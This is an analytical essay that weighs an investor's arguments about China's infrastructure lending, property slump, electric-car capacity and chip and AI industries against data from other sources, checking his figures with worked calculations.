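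Luk defends this spending on grounds of fairness. He told Hsu that China spread infrastructure across the country "peanut butter style", with rich regions in effect subsidising poor ones that could not have afforded it. He recalled that fifteen years earlier many Chinese people worried that growth was leaving the inland provinces behind, and he thinks slower growth was one of the drawbacks of correcting this.

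The argument is serious, and low returns do not refute it, because a government may reasonably build a road to a poor county at a loss. But a loan is an odd way to subsidize a poor county, because the county receives a subsidy only if someone else eventually repays the loan. Otherwise, the county is left with a debt it cannot afford. In November 2024 the finance ministry announced that local governments would replace 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt with official bonds over five years. This lowers their interest payments, but they still owe the principal, and fewer developers now want their land.

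### The wrong homes in the wrong places

Luk calls property and infrastructure "necessary evils". They earn low returns, but 1.4 billion people need somewhere to live, and because land is scarce, China has to build upwards. He believes the property bubble was smaller than many people thought. He thinks China wasted money on housing mostly by building homes in the wrong places, and less by building too many overall.

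Luk blames the way local governments raised money from land. Selling plots to developers worked well in Shanghai, where people wanted to live, but badly in Guizhou, a poor south-western province that ended up with too many homes. The largest cities had too few homes. Their governments did not want many newcomers because they would have had to provide them with social services.

*Overbuilt?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI), strongly supports the geographical part of this argument. It reports that about 80% of construction took place in hundreds of smaller, poorer cities with slower growth and shrinking populations. But the same figure makes Luk's distinction between bad distribution and a national surplus harder to maintain. When so much of the building is in places that people are leaving, bad distribution amounts to a national surplus, because empty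 buildings in Guizhou can't meet demand in Shanghai.

Figures on living space support the same conclusion. China had 49 square metres per person in 2021, about as much as Britain or France, which are far richer. This weakens the argument that China was still making up a basic housing shortage, although some cities may lack enough decent housing and many older flats need replacing. SCCEI also finds that property investment adds less to a city's growth as its housing stock increases.

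The property market had not recovered by 2026. Continuum Economics, drawing on IMF figures from February, saw sales stabilising and prices falling more slowly than in 2024, but judged that there were still too many unsold completed homes. Governments were buying some of them for social housing, and developers were finishing new homes faster. Fudge reports in *The Treasure Ships* that by mid-2026 new-home prices across seventy cities had fallen year on year for 35 months in a row, and property investment was down about 16%.

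### Who lost money

Luk told Hsu that the losses fell mainly on the richest 5 to 10%, who had bought second and third homes as speculation. Most other owners live in their only home, so in his view its market price makes little difference to them. He thinks Beijing chose to let the affluent bear the losses while it protected the jobs and incomes of farmers and blue-collar workers.

Falling property prices also hit households far less wealthy than the richest, who probably lost the most money because they owned the most property. Rogoff and Yang (2026) put real estate at around 70% of private wealth in China and expect the recent price falls to have a pronounced effect on household consumption. A family with one flat may have counted on it to pay for retirement or a child's wedding, so it may save more when the price falls, even if it never meant to sell. Continuum Economics' *China* notes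 that most buyers had put down deposits of about 30%, which kept many out of negative equity but did not stop them feeling poorer.

SCCEI's *China's Property Slump Can Curb Growth for Years* estimates that a 10% fall in home prices cuts household spending by 1.5 to 2.3%. With prices down 20% by official figures and 40% by unofficial ones, it puts the lost consumption at 2 to 4% of GDP. A loss of 3% of GDP would be about 7.5% of all household consumption. If the richest tenth of households did 30% of the spending and accounted for the whole loss, they would have had to cut their spending by a quarter. More likely, many ordinary families also spent less.

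Household spending was still far from recovered in 2024. The Overshoot's *Deeper Inside the Chinese Consumer Spending Data* finds a very large shortfall since 2019 on every measure it tries, which is hard to reconcile with Luk's view that the malaise was largely confined to the affluent. Chinese households have room to spend more, since they save a third of their income, according to China Leadership Monitor.

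In April 2024, Luk expected that wealthy households would eventually accept their losses and start spending again. He took the lack of a large stimulus as a sign that the economy was doing reasonably well. He said Beijing prefers to support demand by keeping people in work and letting them spend what they earn. With fewer homes to build, much of that work would have to come from clean energy and advanced manufacturing.

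## Manufacturing, electric cars and AI: the argument from industry experience

Luk expects factories to take over from construction because China's workforce has changed. He told Hsu that the people who built the country in the 2000s belonged to a huge blue-collar generation. Its largest age group was born in 1985 or 1986, and he thought at least 95% of them never went to college. They worked first in export factories, then in property and infrastructure after the 2008 financial crisis. By 2024, 10 to 11 million people a year were leaving colleges and vocational schools, and companies like the carmaker BYD were hiring graduates by the tens of thousands.

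The 95% figure is too high. Chinese colleges admitted roughly 4 million students a year in 2003 and 2004, when people born in 1985 and 1986 turned eighteen. Each of those birth years had more than 20 million people, so closer to 80% were not admitted. The change since then is still large. Hsu said that young Chinese now go to college at about the American rate and are about twice as likely to study science, technology, engineering or maths.

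But producing more graduates does not by itself create jobs for them. In June 2023, official unemployment among urban 16- to 24-year-olds reached 21.3%, and the statistics bureau then stopped publishing the figure for several months. Luk's argument explains why China was able to move into advanced manufacturing, but it is much less useful for judging whether there will be enough of that work for graduates.

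### Learning by making things

Graduates are only part of Luk's explanation, because he thinks people learn the most important skills on the job. Economists call this learning by doing, which means that workers and companies get better at making a product mainly by making it. Luk says Chinese policymakers have long encouraged taking on work for this reason. A factory that copies a foreign product learns how to cut the metal, train staff and find suppliers, and can later use those skills to make its own product.

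He sees the reverse in the United States. He told Hsu that manufacturing is a "mentor apprentice business", and that when American companies moved production to South Korea and Taiwan, and later to China, they taught the foreign factory owners and stopped training young Americans. After several decades, few people were left to pass the knowledge on, and the suppliers had moved to Asia too. Luk thinks Tesla could bring some of this knowledge back from its Shanghai factory, but he did not see it happening on a large scale.

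In another example, China developed specialised machines that travel along high-speed rail track, checking that it is smooth and that the metal has not worn out. A country with only one or two high-speed lines would have had little reason to design them.

Luk complains that economists concentrate on trade flows and miss this accumulated skill, which he calls "significant, hard to measure but significant". That is a little unfair to economists, since Kenneth Arrow published a well-known theory of learning by doing in 1962. Engineers also have a rough way to measure it, the learning curve, in which each doubling of all the units ever made cuts the cost of the next one by a similar percentage. If the saving is 20%, then going from 1 million batteries to 8 million takes three doublings and roughly halves the cost:

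0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

Luk did not give a figure for any Chinese industry. Without one, one could justify almost any loss-making factory by the skills its workers might be gaining. The learning curve also gives every company the same reason to build early and sell cheaply, because the company that makes the most learns the fastest. When dozens of companies do this at once, they can start a price war.

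### Huawei and three phases of investment

Luk's best example is Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, which he watched from the American side of the industry while at Investcorp. The firm had invested in a Texas software company, and Huawei began to come up at meetings in 2005 and 2006. Americans in the industry were already worried about national security, but they assumed Huawei was only copying code from its American rival Cisco and would never catch up.

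Over the next fifteen years, by Luk's account, Huawei went from being late to 3G, the third generation of mobile networks, to roughly catching up with 4G and taking the lead with 5G. He thinks the same has since happened in solar power and electric cars.

Huawei's case shows that the investors around Luk were wrong to treat copying as proof that a company could not innovate. It is weaker evidence about why Huawei succeeded. The company also had a vast home market, state support and a large research budget, and one example cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of its engineers' experience. Luk did not discuss any Chinese industry that had decades of practice and still fell short.

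Cars come close to being a counterexample to the argument from experience. China's big state-owned carmakers had been making cars for much longer than BYD, so experience alone should have put them ahead. ChinaTalk's *The Rise of China's Electric Vehicle Industry* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Fengming Lu, gives most of the credit to entrepreneurs and local officials, who raised private and foreign capital and used personal connections to get around both the state-owned carmakers and Beijing's rules. On this account, experience mostly helped companies that had to compete for customers.

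Luk returned to the history of investment in China on *China Tech Talk* in February 2026. According to Huang's episode notes, China first put domestic and foreign money into export factories. Private home ownership in the late 1990s made a property boom possible, and the boom sped up after the financial crisis, when officials had many projects ready to start. Money later moved into high technology as Chinese companies became more competitive. Huang writes that each phase "made a lot of sense" for China's stage of development, economic size and demographics.

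The argument is more convincing about the order of the phases than about their length. A country short of homes should build them, but that does not establish when it should stop, and the property slump suggests that China kept building for too long. In 2024 Luk himself dated the effort to deflate the bubble to about ten years earlier.

According to the notes, investment in clean energy and the electricity network will probably continue under the next five-year plan, as China tries to depend less on other countries for energy and technology. The notes list planned spending by State Grid, the main network company, as 4 billion yuan over the period. This must be a mistake for 4 trillion, because China Railway alone planned to spend 520 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

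### Does China need five times as many electric cars?

In April 2024 Luk told Hsu that he disagreed with the mainstream view that China had too much electric-car capacity. He said capacity needed to grow fivefold, which meant installing the equivalent of South Korea's car output every year until 2033. But he also said the growth would take place "over the next 15 years", which would run to 2039 and imply a very different number of cars.

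A fivefold increase means adding four times the starting amount. South Korea made about 4.2 million vehicles in 2023, so each date implies a starting point:

| Adding 4.2 million vehicles a year | Until 2033 | For 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Years of building | 9 | 15 |
| Capacity added | 38 million | 63 million |
| Starting capacity, if this is a fivefold rise | 9.5 million | 15.8 million |
| Final capacity | 47 million | 79 million |

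China made about 9.6 million "new energy vehicles" (battery cars, plug-in hybrids and a few fuel-cell vehicles) in 2023, according to its carmakers' association. The 2033 date therefore fits almost exactly, and the fifteen-year figure was probably a slip. The longer period would also give China enough capacity to make most of the vehicles the world now produces in a year.

The close fit suggests that Luk used output as a stand-in for capacity, which is a problem in an argument about whether factories are standing idle. Nikkei Asia's *China's EV overcapacity spurs global fears of more price cuts* puts China's new-energy-vehicle factories at only about 50% of capacity, while carmakers usually need about 80% to break even. If that was true in 2023, China could already make about 19 million of these vehicles a year. Reaching 47 million would then take two and a half times the existing capacity,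 not five times.

Luk's volume forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The carmakers' association counted 12.9 million new energy vehicles in 2024 and about 16.6 million in 2025. The annual increase over those two years averaged 3.5 million, or about five-sixths of South Korea's yearly vehicle output. A speaker on the podcast in CarCurious' *Detroit's Dunne, China's won?* recalled electric cars rising from about 6% to 50% of sales in a few years.

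Some of this demand may not be real. *China's EV Market Is Imploding*, a Slashdot post quoting *The Atlantic*, describes carmakers passing vehicles to dealers, who register them as sold before any customer has bought them and later sell them cheaply as "used". The practice became common enough for the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, to complain about it. It probably explains only a small part of such a large rise, but it means that sales figures overstate how many cars customers wanted at the listed price.

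Luk's denial of overcapacity looks much worse than his volume forecast. Overcapacity means having more factory capacity than buyers will support at prices that cover costs, so profits matter as well as the number of cars. By mid-2025 the industry was in a long price war. A news article excerpted in *Chinese EV Overcapacity and price wars* reported that price competition had cut BYD's profit in the spring quarter by almost a third from a year earlier. BYD was still making money, but as the world's largest maker of electric cars it should be among the last to suffer. The Chinese government had begun a campaign against "involution", its word for excessive competition.

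The best defence of Luk's position comes from Lu Feng, an economist at Peking University. In Sinification's *PKU Prof. Lu Feng on Chinese Overcapacity*, Lu separates mature industries, such as petrol cars, from fast-growing ones, such as electric cars and batteries. He says underused factories can be normal in a growing industry, because companies build for the demand they expect in a few years.

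TechCentral's *China's car factories run cold as price war masks deep overcapacity* (2025) reports the widely used figure that China could make 55.5 million vehicles a year but used only 49.5% of that capacity in 2024. That capacity includes factories for petrol cars, and many of the idle factories probably belong to companies that electric cars have pushed out of the market.

Lu's defence can also be roughly tested. Suppose electric-car factories were running at half capacity in 2023 and nobody built any more. Output rose by 73% over the next two years, so by 2025 those factories would have been running at about 87% of capacity, comfortably above the break-even point. Demand grew much as Luk and Lu expected, but carmakers kept adding factories, so the price war continued.

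Battery makers have already responded by building less in China. Rhodium Group's *China Global Clean Tech Investment Dashboard* (2025) finds that Chinese factories could make twice as many batteries in 2024 as China needed, and 20% more than the whole world needed. New investment at home fell by 90% from the boom of 2021 and 2022. Chinese companies' investment abroad across the electric-car supply chain rose from an average of $8.5 billion a year in 2018–2021 to $30.4 billion in 2022–2024. Luk may be right that the world needs many more Chinese-designed electric cars, but workers in other countries could make many of them.

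The rest of the forecast depends heavily on exports. China made about 27.5 million vehicles in 2024, by TechCentral's figures. According to *Chinese EV Overcapacity and price wars*, manufacturers export a fifth of their production, which would leave about 22 million for buyers at home. If all of those were electric, a country with capacity for 47 million, running at a healthy 80%, would make about 38 million and need to export 16 million a year. In 2025 China exported about 2.6 million new energy vehicles.

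The home market could grow instead, since far fewer people own cars in China than in rich countries. But Luk told Hsu in the same interview that China does not have room for everyone to own a car, which was part of his case for trains. He also mentioned the risk of new 60% tariffs, though he thought a change in the exchange rate could offset much of their effect. A weaker yuan makes Chinese cars cheaper abroad, but that does not help much if a foreign government is determined to protect its own carmakers and raises the tariff again.

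### Chips and AI

AI barely comes up in the 2024 interview. Hsu asked for introductions to possible customers for his AI company, and Luk agreed. Later, Luk described how China Railway uses "big data and machine learning" to find track faults before they cause trouble, but added, "I'm not sure if it's really AI". Machine learning is usually defined as a branch of AI. Luk's views on AI safety and regulation can't be inferred from his opinions about factories. He discussed neither subject in the interview, and Huang's notes to the February 2026 episode don't mention them.

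In his one relevant prediction, Luk listed telecoms, solar power and electric cars as industries where China had caught up, and said the same was "potentially happening with chips". His caution was sensible because the United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. Chinese chipmakers therefore have to learn without the best tools.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2024 and forecast 805,000 for 2025. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures them, still had to discard many of the chips it made. SemiAnalysis attributes this to inexperience, export controls and the difficulty of making such large chips without flaws. SMIC should gain experience faster as it makes more chips, but export controls still prevent it from buying some machines.

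Huawei is trying to catch up with the American chip designer Nvidia, which is also improving its AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that Huawei set out ambitious plans in 2026 to put more computing power into each chip and connect far more chips together. Nvidia says its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor. Huawei had about fifteen years to catch up in telecoms. To do the same in AI chips, it has to improve faster than Nvidia for years.

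American analysts disagree about whether the restrictions slow China down or lead it to manage without American chips. The argument became heated after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it had trained a strong model for $5.6 million. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) says the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers with fewer chips learn to use them more efficiently. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the conclusion that the controls have backfired and argues for smarter ones.

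The $5.6 million figure is a poor measure of DeepSeek's resources. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* points out that the figure leaves out the cost of buying thousands of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's success is good evidence that Chinese engineers can write efficient software, but it provides little evidence about whether China can make the chips.

Chinese AI models now trail their American counterparts by much less than Chinese chips do. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026 and promised to make it open-weight, meaning that anyone could download and run it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Moonshot's own benchmarks put it about level with two leading American models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, beating them on a few tests and coming close on others. Moonshot has an interest in a flattering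 result, so the real gap may be wider.

Moonshot also charges accordingly. Willison notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek, by contrast, had drawn attention in early 2025 with very low prices.

Of the investment Luk discusses, spending on electricity has the clearest connection to AI, although Huang's notes attribute the grid spending to the pursuit of energy and technological independence and do not mention data centres. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* contrasts China's cheap, plentiful power with the years-long wait for new supply that companies face in the United States. China AI Dispatch's *The Grid* says China builds roughly the equivalent of the whole American grid every few years, increasingly beside the data centres that will use it. Those data centres got about 11% of their power from renewable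 sources in 2023, against a target of 80% by 2030. The newsletter also says that cheap power makes Chinese AI cheaper to run but not better, and that more electricity will not enable China to make advanced chips it does not know how to make.
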